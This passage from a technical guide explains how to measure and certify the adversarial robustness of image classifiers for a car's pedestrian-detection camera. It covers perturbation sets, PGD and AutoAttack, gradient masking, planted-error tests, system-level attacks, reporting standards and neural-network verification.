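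Errors can also arise by accident, without any change that imitates an attack. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary networks with versions trained to resist attacks. Of 50,000 unaltered ImageNet images, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 2,140 (4.3%) that its resistant version got right, although the resistant version was less accurate overall. For other pairs of networks, the share was between about 3% and 5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to fine patterns of the kind that attacks exploit. When they removed the finest detail from the 2,140 images, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly.

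That recovery is weaker evidence than it appears. The images were all chosen from those the network got wrong, so any change to them could only improve its score, and any two imperfect classifiers disagree on some images. Evaluators can learn more from a second result, in which cropping 2% from the edge and enlarging the rest to the old size took 738 images out of the group and brought in 873 others. A slightly shifted camera might produce a similar change. Some images will have moved because the attack-trained network changed its answer, so the 873 aren't all new mistakes by the ordinary one. Still, a change that nobody would notice, and that no attacker chose, altered membership for 3.2% of all the images.

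So Valentin is probably right that dust won't behave like an optimised attack, but wrong to conclude that an evaluator can ignore small changes when the system faces no adversary. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives another reason to attack such a system. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that happens once in a billion, but a search for the worst case may find it.

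The dispute matters less for the upper bound than either side suggests. If the perturbation set contains the dusty image, the bound holds even if dust never resembles an attack, although it may then be very loose. If dust sometimes acted like an attack, that would not show that the set contains the dusty image. For example, one attack that Meyers and colleagues used can change at most 16 pixels, but the speck in the first table covers 400.

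### Accuracy on new photographs

An evaluator might still hope that attacks can at least help pick the classifier that will cope best with new conditions. Taori and colleagues tested this on 204 ImageNet classifiers. One of their natural test sets was ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet photographs that Recht and colleagues had collected.

A classifier that does better on the old photographs usually does better on the new ones, so accuracy on the new ones alone doesn't isolate the effect of robustness. Taori and colleagues used ordinary classifiers to predict accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the old one. A classifier's "effective robustness" is the amount by which its accuracy on the new set exceeds this prediction. If ordinary classifiers with 75% on the old set typically get 63% on the new one, a classifier that gets 75% on the old set and 65% on the new one has an effective robustness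 of 2 percentage points.

Effective robustness to attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For the average over corruptions such as blur, noise and weather, the correlation was 0.24. A few single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors, but training on them didn't help much on the ImageNetV2 photographs.

Video was a partial exception. For each chosen frame of a clip, the testers used whichever close neighbour the classifier did worst on. Those neighbours form a small perturbation set made entirely of images that a camera recorded. Attack-trained classifiers beat the prediction by 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another, but the prediction for them was lower because they were less accurate on ordinary frames. A manufacturer would be better off with the same ResNet-50 network without attack training,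 since the attack-trained versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames of the first collection and 0.7 points less accurate on those of the second.

Newer work mostly agrees. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 classifiers and found no statistically significant correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to either corruptions or new kinds of image, such as sketches. They contradict two earlier studies on this point. They also compared groups of similar networks that differed in training. The scores are accuracy after the change divided by accuracy on unaltered images:

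| Training | Attacks | Corruptions | New kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| On attacked images | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary (another group) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Long training with a recipe called A1 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The A1 recipe made networks nearly four times as robust to attacks but almost useless on corrupted images. Attack error would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing between these networks for a camera used in the rain.

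*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarial changes can improve accuracy under a distribution shift in specific circumstances, where earlier work had found a trade-off. In one of its settings, a misleading cue accompanies the label 95% of the time in the training data but not in the test data. Whether attack training helps seems to depend on what the network has learned to rely on in the training data.

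These findings are consistent with the bounding theorem. The usual perturbation sets contain only altered versions of an existing photograph, so they exclude a new photograph of a different dog, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. But the findings do mean that an evaluator shouldn't expect a low attack error on one set to carry over to disturbances outside it.

### From a list of disturbances to a perturbation set

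The list of causes from Meyers and colleagues is a reasonable start for a camera. They also mention lost data packets, and an evaluator would add the knocked mount and whatever the supplier's data sheet and the repair records contain. Each entry then needs an image operation, a range and a method of search. The ranges below are invented:

| Disturbance | Image operation | Range | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
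| Knocked mount | Rotate and shift | 3° and 4 pixels each way | Grid |
| Fog | Blend with grey | *t* from 0 to 0.8 | Grid |
| Dust on the lens | Darken a soft-edged disc | Up to 24 pixels wide and up to 100% darker (black) | Attack on position, width and darkness |
| Dead pixels | Any value | Up to 16 pixels | Attack with an ℓ0 limit |
| Sensor noise | Change each pixel separately | Up to 4 steps | Attack with an ℓ∞ limit |
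| Lost data | Black out a band of rows | Up to 8 rows | Grid |

The ranges should come from measurements. For sensor noise, the evaluator can film a uniform surface and measure how much each pixel varies. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a step. With a limit of 2 steps, or four standard deviations, about 23 of an image's 360,960 pixels exceed the limit on average, so practically every image breaks the coverage condition. With a limit of 4 steps, only about one image in 2 billion does. This last figure assumes that the noise still follows the bell curve eight standard deviations out, which a few hours of film cannot confirm.

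To model dust and flare, the evaluator needs pairs of photographs of the same scene, one taken with a clean lens and one with a dirty lens. The evaluator then finds the disc that, when applied to the clean picture, brings it closest to the dirty one. If pixels in the two pictures still differ by up to 3 steps, the set of allowed changes must let every pixel change by up to 3 more steps after the disc is applied. Otherwise, the set will include a simplified version of dust but exclude the effect of real dust.

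People should then label the most extreme versions without having seen the originals. If they can't tell what an image shows, the range of changes is too wide to test the classifier fairly. For example, a black disc 24 pixels wide can hide a distant pedestrian who is 20 pixels tall. The evaluator may remove that version from the set, but the pedestrian is still on the road and the car will still fail to detect them. Removing the version moves the risk from the worst-case error to *q*, the probability of an image outside the set, so another safeguard has to handle it, such as a sensor that detects a blocked lens.

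Disturbances also occur together, so the set has to include combinations such as a tilted camera in fog with a dirty lens. The grid for the mount has 3,969 versions of each image, and combining these with nine fog densities gives 35,721. A computer labelling 10,000 images a second would need an hour to label every version of 1,000 images. If a speck of dust of fixed size can also sit at any pixel, each image has 13 billion versions, and labelling them all would take 15 days. A grid that large is impractical, so the evaluator has to use an attack instead, which may miss errors.

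The evaluator can test the finished set of image changes on photographs that were not used to set the ranges. If the set reproduces all of 299 new pairs, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of such images lie outside it, provided the pairs are typical of the camera's use. A stricter claim needs far more pairs or a physical argument about the lens and sensor. The evaluator should fix the set before running any attack, since otherwise it is tempting to drop the disturbance that the classifier handles worst. They should also report the attack error for each disturbance as well as for the whole set. Engineers need to know, for example, if changing each pixel independently fools the classifier on 60% of the images while fog and a tilted mount fool it on 0.1%.

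## Running an attack strong enough to count

After fixing the perturbation set, the evaluator has to search it for errors. Nobody can tell from an attack alone how many errors it misses, but an evaluator can show that an attack is too weak. The attacks used in many published evaluations were later found to be too weak. Most papers on this topic report accuracy under attack, which is 100% minus the attack error.

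### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and takes one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common attack, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the formula for an ℓ∞ limit. In slightly simplified notation, it is

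δₜ = proj(δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x* + δₜ₋₁, *y*)))

Here δₜ is the change to the image *x* after *t* steps, and α is the step size. The loss *L* grows as the network gives the correct label *y* a lower probability, and ∇*L* is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel whose gradient is non-zero moves by the full α. The projection, proj, then moves any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it.

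An example image has two pixels, and *a* and *b* are the changes to their brightness. The classifier outputs "pedestrian" if the score 5 + *a* + 0.2*b* + 0.25*ab* is above zero. Each pixel's brightness may change by up to 4 steps, and α is 2. The loss rises when the score falls, so the attack darkens a pixel if the score's slope for that pixel is positive and brightens it if the slope is negative.

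| Iteration | Slopes for *a* and *b* | *a*, *b* after the step | *a*, *b* after the projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 0.2 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.5, −0.3 | −4, 0 | −4, 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0, −0.8 | −6, 2 | −4, 2 | −0.6 |

In the third iteration, the step takes the first pixel to −6, and the projection returns it to −4. The score is now negative, so the attack has found an error. The fast gradient sign method uses the first pair of slopes to darken both pixels by 4, which leaves a score of 4.2. It misses the error because darkening the first pixel reverses the effect of darkening the second.

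For CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues limit perturbations to 8 brightness levels and use a step size of 2. They run 10 iterations per attack during training and 40 during testing. PGD usually starts from a random point in the perturbation set because the search can get stuck where no small step raises the loss. Repeating it from other starting points gives it more chances to avoid getting stuck.

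The method also works for disturbances described by a few numbers. For a speck of dust, the attack would compute the gradient with respect to the speck's position, width and darkness, then project each value back into its permitted range.

### Four attacks instead of one

PGD can fail just because a network's final scores are large. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes no image's label, so the network makes the same errors. But if the correct label used to lead by 5 points, it now leads by 5,000. The usual loss converts the scores to probabilities, which gives the runner-up a probability of about *e*⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds that to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

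AutoAttack reduces such problems by running four attacks that have different weaknesses and need no manual tuning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, list its components:

- A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual loss.
- The same algorithm with a loss that compares differences between scores, so multiplying the scores has no effect. It aims at particular wrong labels.
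- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
- Square Attack, which tries random square patches and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. It uses the scores but no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as an error if any of them succeeds. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard.

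The *RobustBench* documentation, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network labelled 46 of them correctly before the attack. Ordinary PGD left 29 correct, and self-adjusting PGD left 27. Repeating self-adjusting PGD with the second loss left 26, an accuracy of 52% after only half of AutoAttack. On the full test set, the same network keeps 59.53% under all four attacks. This accuracy is higher despite the stronger attack because 50 images are a small sample, with a 95% interval from 37% to 66%.

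The difference between PGD and AutoAttack varies a lot from network to network. The first two rows below come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, which used the same 1,000 images for both attacks. The third comes from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), whose network was trained on single-step attacks.

| Network | Images | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
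|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 46.5% (100 iterations) | 42.2% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 63.9% (100 iterations) | 62.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 51.3% (50 iterations) | 42.4% |

Bartoldson and colleagues put the difference at about one point for their own 40-iteration attack, which uses a different loss. So an evaluator can't run PGD and subtract a standard correction from the result.

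Switching to a different attack may lower a network's accuracy more than running more iterations of the same one. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a network trained on PGD images kept 52.0% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, 46.7% under 10 iterations of PGD, and 45.9% under 40. Its accuracy was 43.6% under only 10 iterations of BETA, an attack that tries each wrong label separately. The choice of attack also affects comparisons between networks. A second network, trained by another method, was 2.5 points more accurate than the first under 40 iterations of PGD but only 1.2 points more accurate under BETA.

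### Attacks without gradients

Some systems return only their outputs, and others have gradients that don't help an attack. An attacker who can see the scores could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, but for the car's camera this takes 360,960 extra images per iteration. At 10,000 images a second, attacking 1,000 images for forty iterations each would take 17 days. Practical attacks such as Square Attack change many pixels at once, which gives a less precise direction.

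A short list of numbers is much easier to search. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, to find pictures on which two classifiers disagree. It searches over 130 numbers that control an image generator. The search runs for at most 500 rounds, trying 22 candidates in each and moving the next round towards the better ones. The same method would suit a speck of dust, which takes only four numbers to describe.

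A label-only attack needs only the classifier's output, "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". To attack a photograph of a pedestrian, it can start from a photograph of the empty road, which the classifier labels "no pedestrian", and blend the two. The label changes somewhere between them, and halving the interval ten times locates that point to within a thousandth of the distance. The attack then tries small random changes to the blended image, keeping each one that brings it closer to the original while the label stays "no pedestrian". If the image enters the perturbation set, where the correct label is still "pedestrian", the attack has found an error. This often requires classifying thousands of images per photograph, but it works on a finished product whose internals nobody can inspect.

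### Hidden gradients

Suppose a developer tries to stop attacks by rounding every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network processes it. Pixels of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a tiny change usually has no effect. Because the gradient is zero almost everywhere, PGD stays where it started and the network looks robust. But the errors are still there, and rounding can amplify a small change. Raising a pixel from 103 to 105 raises its rounded value by 16, from 96 to 112.

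Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. It can happen without the developer intending it. Randomness in the network and activation functions with jumps can have a similar effect.

An evaluator who knows about the rounding can adapt the attack. The attack still rounds the image when it computes the label, but when it computes the gradient it treats rounding as if it left each pixel unchanged. This gradient is approximate but usually points in a useful direction. If a system adds random noise, the attack can average the gradient over many draws of the noise. An evaluator therefore has to read how a defence works before attacking it, because an attack written for ordinary networks may fail to find errors that are still there.

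Croce and colleagues avoid much of this work by restricting which networks they admit to RobustBench. A network must generally have non-zero gradients, and it must not use randomness or solve an optimisation problem each time it labels an image. They argue that defences which break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder. They also invite submissions of adapted attacks, and want to publish the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network.

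An evaluator can also look for signs of hidden gradients in the results. A label-only attack has less information than a gradient attack, so if it finds errors that the gradient attack missed, the gradients are probably misleading. If 1,000 iterations find clearly more errors than 100, the search had not finished after 100. An ℓ∞ limit of 255 pixel-value steps allows every possible image, so an attack that reaches only 80% error at that limit has missed errors, unless the classifier gives every image the same label.

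Passing these checks is weak evidence that an attack is strong. For example, an attack with a gradient of zero gives the same result after 10 iterations as after 10,000, so it appears to have converged. An automatic check in *Auto-ART* (2026) flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, but with so few cases, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 62% to almost 100%.

### Planting an error

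When an attack finds no errors, the network may be robust or the attack may have searched badly. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a binarization test to tell the difference. The test plants an error in a copy of the network and checks whether the attack finds it.

1. The evaluator takes a test image and makes random altered versions of it, most of them well inside the perturbation set and at least one exactly at its limit.
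2. The network processes all of them, but the evaluator removes its last layer and records the values that this layer would have received.
3. The evaluator trains a new last layer with two labels, one for the original and the inner versions and one for the versions at the limit. If the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly, the evaluator skips the image.
4. The evaluator attacks this new classifier with the attack from the original evaluation. A successful change certainly exists, because the versions at the limit have the other label.

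The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. The new classifier keeps almost all of the original network, including most things that could mask its gradients, so an attack that fails on the new classifier can't be trusted on the original either.

The planted errors must also be hard to find by luck. To check this, the evaluator tries about as many random changes as the attack used and records how often one succeeds. The test gets harder with more inner versions and easier with more versions at the limit. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If random changes then succeed nearly as often, the result is not evidence that the attack is effective.

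They applied the test to 13 published defences, all of which had turned out to be weaker than their developers reported. The original attacks failed the test in 11 cases. The test missed the other two flawed evaluations. One used a sound attack but set it to avoid the classifier's own answer instead of the correct label, so the attack corrected some of the classifier's mistakes. The test can't detect this because its new classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other case, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

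Four of the improved attacks also failed, even though they had broken the defences. Even stronger attacks on those defences probably exist.

Planted errors may be easier to find than the network's own, so an attack that scores 0.95 may find fewer than 95% of the real ones. The test can show that an attack is too weak, but it can't provide a value for *m*, the term in the failure-rate bound for the share of images whose errors the attack misses.

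### Claims that fell

Two of the 13 defences had not been broken before Zimmermann and colleagues examined them. Sarkar and colleagues, who developed one of the two, had reported 60.15% accuracy under attack. Their attack scored 0.04, meaning it missed the planted error on 96% of the images. Their evaluation code had left the network's batch normalisation layers unfrozen, so the layers adjusted to the images they processed and the network behaved differently during the attack. Freezing the layers and raising PGD iterations from 20 to 75 cut the accuracy to 1% or less.

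The other defence, by Yang and colleagues, used a detector to reject altered images. They reported 99% accuracy under attack, but their attack tried to fool only the classifier, not the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that also made the network's internal values resemble those of an ordinary image, so that the detector would accept the altered one. This attack reduced accuracy to below 12%.

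The measured accuracy of a defence by Mustafa and colleagues depended on which standard attack the evaluator chose. It was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under the self-adjusting version and 0.71% under FAB. In these comparisons, as in the case Uesato and colleagues described, the set of allowed perturbations stayed the same and only the search within it improved.

Networks trained on attacked images can also turn out less accurate than reported, but by a much smaller margin. For example, the accuracy of one RobustBench entry, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, fell from a reported 58% to 53.42% under AutoAttack. Zimmermann and colleagues describe this kind of training as the only general-purpose defence that had remained effective over time, apart from methods with a mathematical guarantee.

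### The best networks now

RobustBench's tables list the following records. The last column, from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), gives the best accuracy of any ordinary network on unaltered images.

| Images and limit | Best accuracy under attack | The same network on unaltered images | Best ordinary network on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8 steps | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
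| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 99.50% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4 steps | 59.68% | 78.62% | 91.00% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network in the first row. Progress has been slow since then, and the newest networks in the CIFAR-10 table were still from 2024 when Bunzel compiled his comparison in July 2026.

The record accuracies depend on who measured them. Bunzel lists a network called MeanSparse at 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10%. Someone has probably found a stronger attack on it, since RobustBench is meant to list the lowest known accuracy. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues report 71.0% under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters. The table doesn't include their network, and its ImageNet record is far lower.

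The bounding argument could not show that any of these networks meets a strict safety target. An accuracy of 73.71% under attack means an error rate of 26.29%, about 2.6 million times a target of 10⁻⁷.

Part of that 26.29% may not be due to mistakes by the network. Bartoldson and colleagues showed attacked images to people in a small study and estimated that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of them. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels, and a well-aimed change of 8 steps can make a horse look like something else. With that perturbation set, even a classifier that always agreed with people would have an attack error of about 10%. Bartoldson and colleagues' projections for ever larger networks also level off at around 90% accuracy under attack.

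Choosing a network for its low attack error can also make the car less safe. The record holder in the first row mislabels 6.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while the best ordinary network mislabels 0.5%, so the record holder would fail about 13 times as often in good conditions. The networks also differ in design, so not all of this difference comes from the training method. Bunzel finds that networks trained to resist attacks lose an average of 7.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

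### Attacking the whole system

A leaderboard attack changes the pixels that go straight into the network. In a car, software first compresses and resizes the picture, a chip runs the network at reduced precision, and the braking logic combines several labels. Because the car's system differs from the bare network in these ways, the attack error measured on the network alone is not even a lower bound on the worst-case error of the system in the car.

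Small differences in image preparation can affect results. Croce and colleagues once took a set of corrupted ImageNet images that were already 224 × 224 pixels, enlarged them to 256 × 256, and cropped them back to 224 × 224. Removing this unnecessary step swapped the top two networks in the ranking.

Resizing can enlarge a disturbance. A common version of bicubic interpolation computes a new pixel halfway between old ones with the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 in each direction. If every camera pixel can change by 4 steps, an attacker can raise the pixels with positive weights and lower the others. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1.25 in each direction, so the new pixel can change by up to 4 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 6.25 steps. An attack that changes the resized picture by at most 4 steps would miss these larger changes. Averaging shrinks isolated faults, since a dead pixel that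 is off by 200 steps shifts the average of four pixels by only 50. The evaluator should therefore alter the picture where the disturbance occurs and then process it with the car's own software.

**Compression** rounds numbers, so it masks gradients as the rounding defence does, and the attack needs the same adaptation. It can also erase a change that fooled the network before compression. Video formats such as H.265 store many frames as differences from their neighbours, so altering one frame can affect later ones. For a first test, an evaluator can use RobustBench's set of ImageNet pictures with H.265 compression and bit errors.

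Many chips use **low-precision arithmetic** to save time and power. They store a network's weights as 8-bit whole numbers, and this rounding can change the label of an image near the boundary between two labels. The evaluator can attack a full-precision copy of the network, save the altered images with pixel values rounded to whole brightness steps, and run them on the real chip. The evaluator should count only the images that the chip also mislabels. This gives a valid lower bound on the failure rate but misses errors that exist only on the chip, so the evaluator should also run a label-only attack on the chip.

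Rejection thresholds let the system withhold a label when the network's confidence is low or a detector flags the image. The evaluator must first decide whether a rejection counts as a failure. It may not if the car can respond by slowing down safely, but if the brake does nothing without a label, rejecting an image of a pedestrian is as bad as missing the pedestrian. Where rejection is safe, the attack has to produce a wrong label that the system accepts. Zimmermann and colleagues test such an attack twice, once with planted errors that the detector accepts and once with planted errors that it rejects, so that an attack that ignores the detector can't pass both tests.

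Detectors also refuse some images they should accept. Zimmermann and colleagues set theirs to refuse 5% of unaltered images. At 30 images a second, that would be 5,400 needless refusals an hour, so the car couldn't slow down for each one.

**When a decision depends on several frames**, the attack must target the decision rather than each frame. In the earlier example, the brake fails only if the classifier misses the pedestrian in all of the last ten images. Suppose that a speck on the left of the lens hides the person in the first five images and a speck on the right hides them in the last five. An attack on each image separately would find a 100% error rate. But a speck stays in place during the sequence, and no single speck makes the brake fail. The attack should therefore use one speck for all ten images and search for a position where even the image with the lowest loss is misclassified.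 Sensor noise is different in every image, so for noise the evaluator can attack the ten images separately and count the sequence as a failure if all ten attacks succeed. This doesn't work if the system uses information from earlier frames, because an error in one image may then affect the next.

### What the report has to state

Someone who reads an attack error needs enough detail to repeat the attack and to judge whether it was strong. Submissions to RobustBench name the network design, the size limit, any additional training data and the accuracy with and without an attack, and for ImageNet they also specify how the pictures were prepared. A safety evaluation needs more than that:

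- **Images:** how many there were, where they came from, and the confidence interval for the result. If the unit is an encounter, the report should count encounters.
- **Perturbation set:** every disturbance with its range, the point in the system where the evaluator applied it, and the share of altered images that people still gave the original label.
- **Failures:** how the evaluator counted refusals and images that the system got wrong without any change.
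- **System:** the software version and the chip, and whether the errors recurred on the finished system.
- **Attacks:** the loss, the step size, the number of iterations and restarts for each attack, and how the evaluator adapted it. The report should give the result of each attack as well as the combined result.
- **Strength:** results with more iterations, with very large changes and with a label-only attack, and the score for planted errors next to that of random changes.

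The size of the smallest successful change is also useful, because two classifiers can both have an attack error of 100% even if one fails after the slightest change and the other only just below the limit (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024, *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*). An attack can overestimate this size, because it may miss a smaller change that would also succeed. Siedel and colleagues found that several attacks in a widely used software package were poorly suited to measuring it. The package's PGD attacks, for instance, continued to the full limit after the label had already changed. They got better results by stopping the attack at the first step that produced a wrong label.

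A usable result for the car might read as follows, with invented numbers: "The combined attacks found errors on 240 of 1,000 independently chosen photographs (24%, 95% interval 21% to 27%). The system got 10 of those 240 wrong even without alteration. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 4 steps at the sensor, before compression and resizing. All 240 errors recurred on the car's chip. Running ten times as many iterations found 3 more errors, and a label-only attack found none that the others had missed. The main attack found 98% of planted errors, and random changes found 4% of them."

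## Proving that no error exists near an image

An evaluator needs proofs instead of attacks to bound the worst-case error from above. The certified error, which is the share of images not proven safe, then replaces *a* + *m* in the failure-rate bound. The evaluator no longer has to guess *m*, the share of images whose errors the attack misses.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls a verification method exact if it always determines whether an image has a misclassified version nearby, and conservative if it may give no answer even when there is none. Conservative methods are faster, so they work on larger networks.

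### Intervals through a two-neuron network

Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest conservative methods. It works layer by layer, computing lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value as the pixels vary within their limits.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and each may become up to one brightness step brighter or darker. The changes *a* and *b* then lie between −1 and 1. The network has two neurons, and each outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise:

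*h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *a*)

score = 1.5 − *h*₁ + *h*₂

A score above zero means "pedestrian". The unaltered image has a score of 1.5.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | −2 | 2 |
| *h*₁ | 0 | 2 |
| *a* | −1 | 1 |
| *h*₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 1.5 − 2 + 0 = −0.5 | 1.5 − 0 + 1 = 2.5 |

The lowest value is negative, so the method gives no proof. But no real image has a score of −0.5. That would require both *h*₁ = 2 and *h*₂ = 0, and *h*₁ reaches 2 only if *a* = 1, which makes *h*₂ equal to 1. The intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same pixel. The true minimum is 0.5, so the image is safe.

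If each pixel may change by up to *L* steps, the interval method gives a minimum of 1.5 − 2*L*, while the true minimum is 1.5 − *L*. The method therefore proves safety only for limits below 0.75 steps, although the first error appears at 1.5. In a deeper network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, so the overestimate tends to grow with each layer.

### Splitting the problem into cases

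A neuron of this kind is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its sum. Once it is clear which neurons are on, the score is a simple linear formula, and its minimum is easy to find. The example needs three cases:

1. If *a* + *b* is negative, the first neuron is off. The score is 1.5 + *h*₂, which is at least 1.5.
2. If *a* + *b* is zero or more and *a* is negative, only the first neuron is on. The score is 1.5 − *a* − *b*, which is above 0.5 because *a* is negative and *b* is at most 1.
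3. If *a* + *b* and *a* are both zero or more, both neurons are on. The score is 1.5 − *a* − *b* + *a* = 1.5 − *b*, which is at least 0.5.

The score is positive in every case, so the image is safe. The first case didn't need a split on the second neuron, because its minimum was already positive. Splitting only the unresolved cases is called branch and bound. If the pixels could change by two steps, the third case would include *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, with a score of −0.5. The program would then return that image as an error.

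The verification work can double with every neuron that might be on or off, so 20 such neurons give up to about a million cases and 100 give up to about 10³⁰. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that shows why no program is likely to avoid this growth on every network. Each problem uses a small network built from a 3-SAT formula, which is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. The network has a forbidden input exactly when some choice of values meets all the conditions. A program that verified every network quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm that does.

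Some networks can still be checked in practice. Four programs in the competition solved all 100 of these formulas, which had up to 100 variables. Splitting also made a large difference on 186 problems from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. SuperSimple, an entrant that computes tighter bounds than plain intervals but doesn't split, proved 54 of them. Three programs that do split settled all 186, proving 139 and finding errors in the other 47.

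### The networks that programs can verify

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with straight-line bounds, which keep some of the dependence between neurons that intervals lose. These are its results on the main image-classification problems:

| Task | Network weights | Input values | Proven safe | Error found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
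| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The first row looks better than it should because some of the 18 problems involve changing only one pixel. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet rows look worse than a random sample would because the organisers of those tests removed images that a simple method could already prove safe. The vision transformers are tiny because their designers cut the number of layers to make verification possible.

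The moving-camera test is the closest to the earlier example of the car's knocked camera mount, but it covers only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The mount could turn by 3 degrees, 12,000 times as far. The test also lets each pixel vary independently between its lowest and highest values during the movement, so an error among the resulting images may not correspond to any real camera position.

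Verification programs can contain mistakes. In the main part of the competition, Ladner and colleagues count one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from fourth-placed NeuralSAT, and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. On the vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs that all 200 images were safe, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. That may be a real advance, but this test could hardly expose a false proof, because its designers had removed nearly all images on which an attack succeeded. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but chips round numbers, so a proof with a very small margin may not hold for the network in the car.

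Some methods described as "certification" do not prove that an image has no error nearby. Siedel and colleagues, for example, use the CLEVER score to estimate how far an image is from the nearest error. CLEVER measures how steeply the classifier's output changes at random points near the image and uses those measurements to estimate the steepest slope in that region. The slope could exceed this estimate at a point that was not sampled, so an evaluator cannot count the image as proven safe.

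### The gap between attack error and certified error

α,β-CROWN ran on six networks, for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. Ladner and colleagues report the share of images proven safe and the share on which time ran out, but they don't report the attack error. The "error found" column below gives the share of remaining images, assuming that the program found a misclassified version of each one, as an exact method should if it finishes without a proof.

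| Images and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Error on unaltered images | Error found | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard | 16.5% | 27.4% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 14.6% | 25.4% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 42.8% | 63.2% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Wide | 42.3% | 64.1% | 65.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 58.8% | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Wide | 58.1% | 67.6% | 71.7% |

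The worst-case error on these images lies between the values in the last two columns, which are 27.4% and 34.0% for the standard network in the first row. The wide network in the second row has fewer known errors but a higher certified error. Its certified error is higher only because the program ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, so it may well be the better network. An evaluator who compares networks by certified error alone is partly measuring how easy they are to verify.

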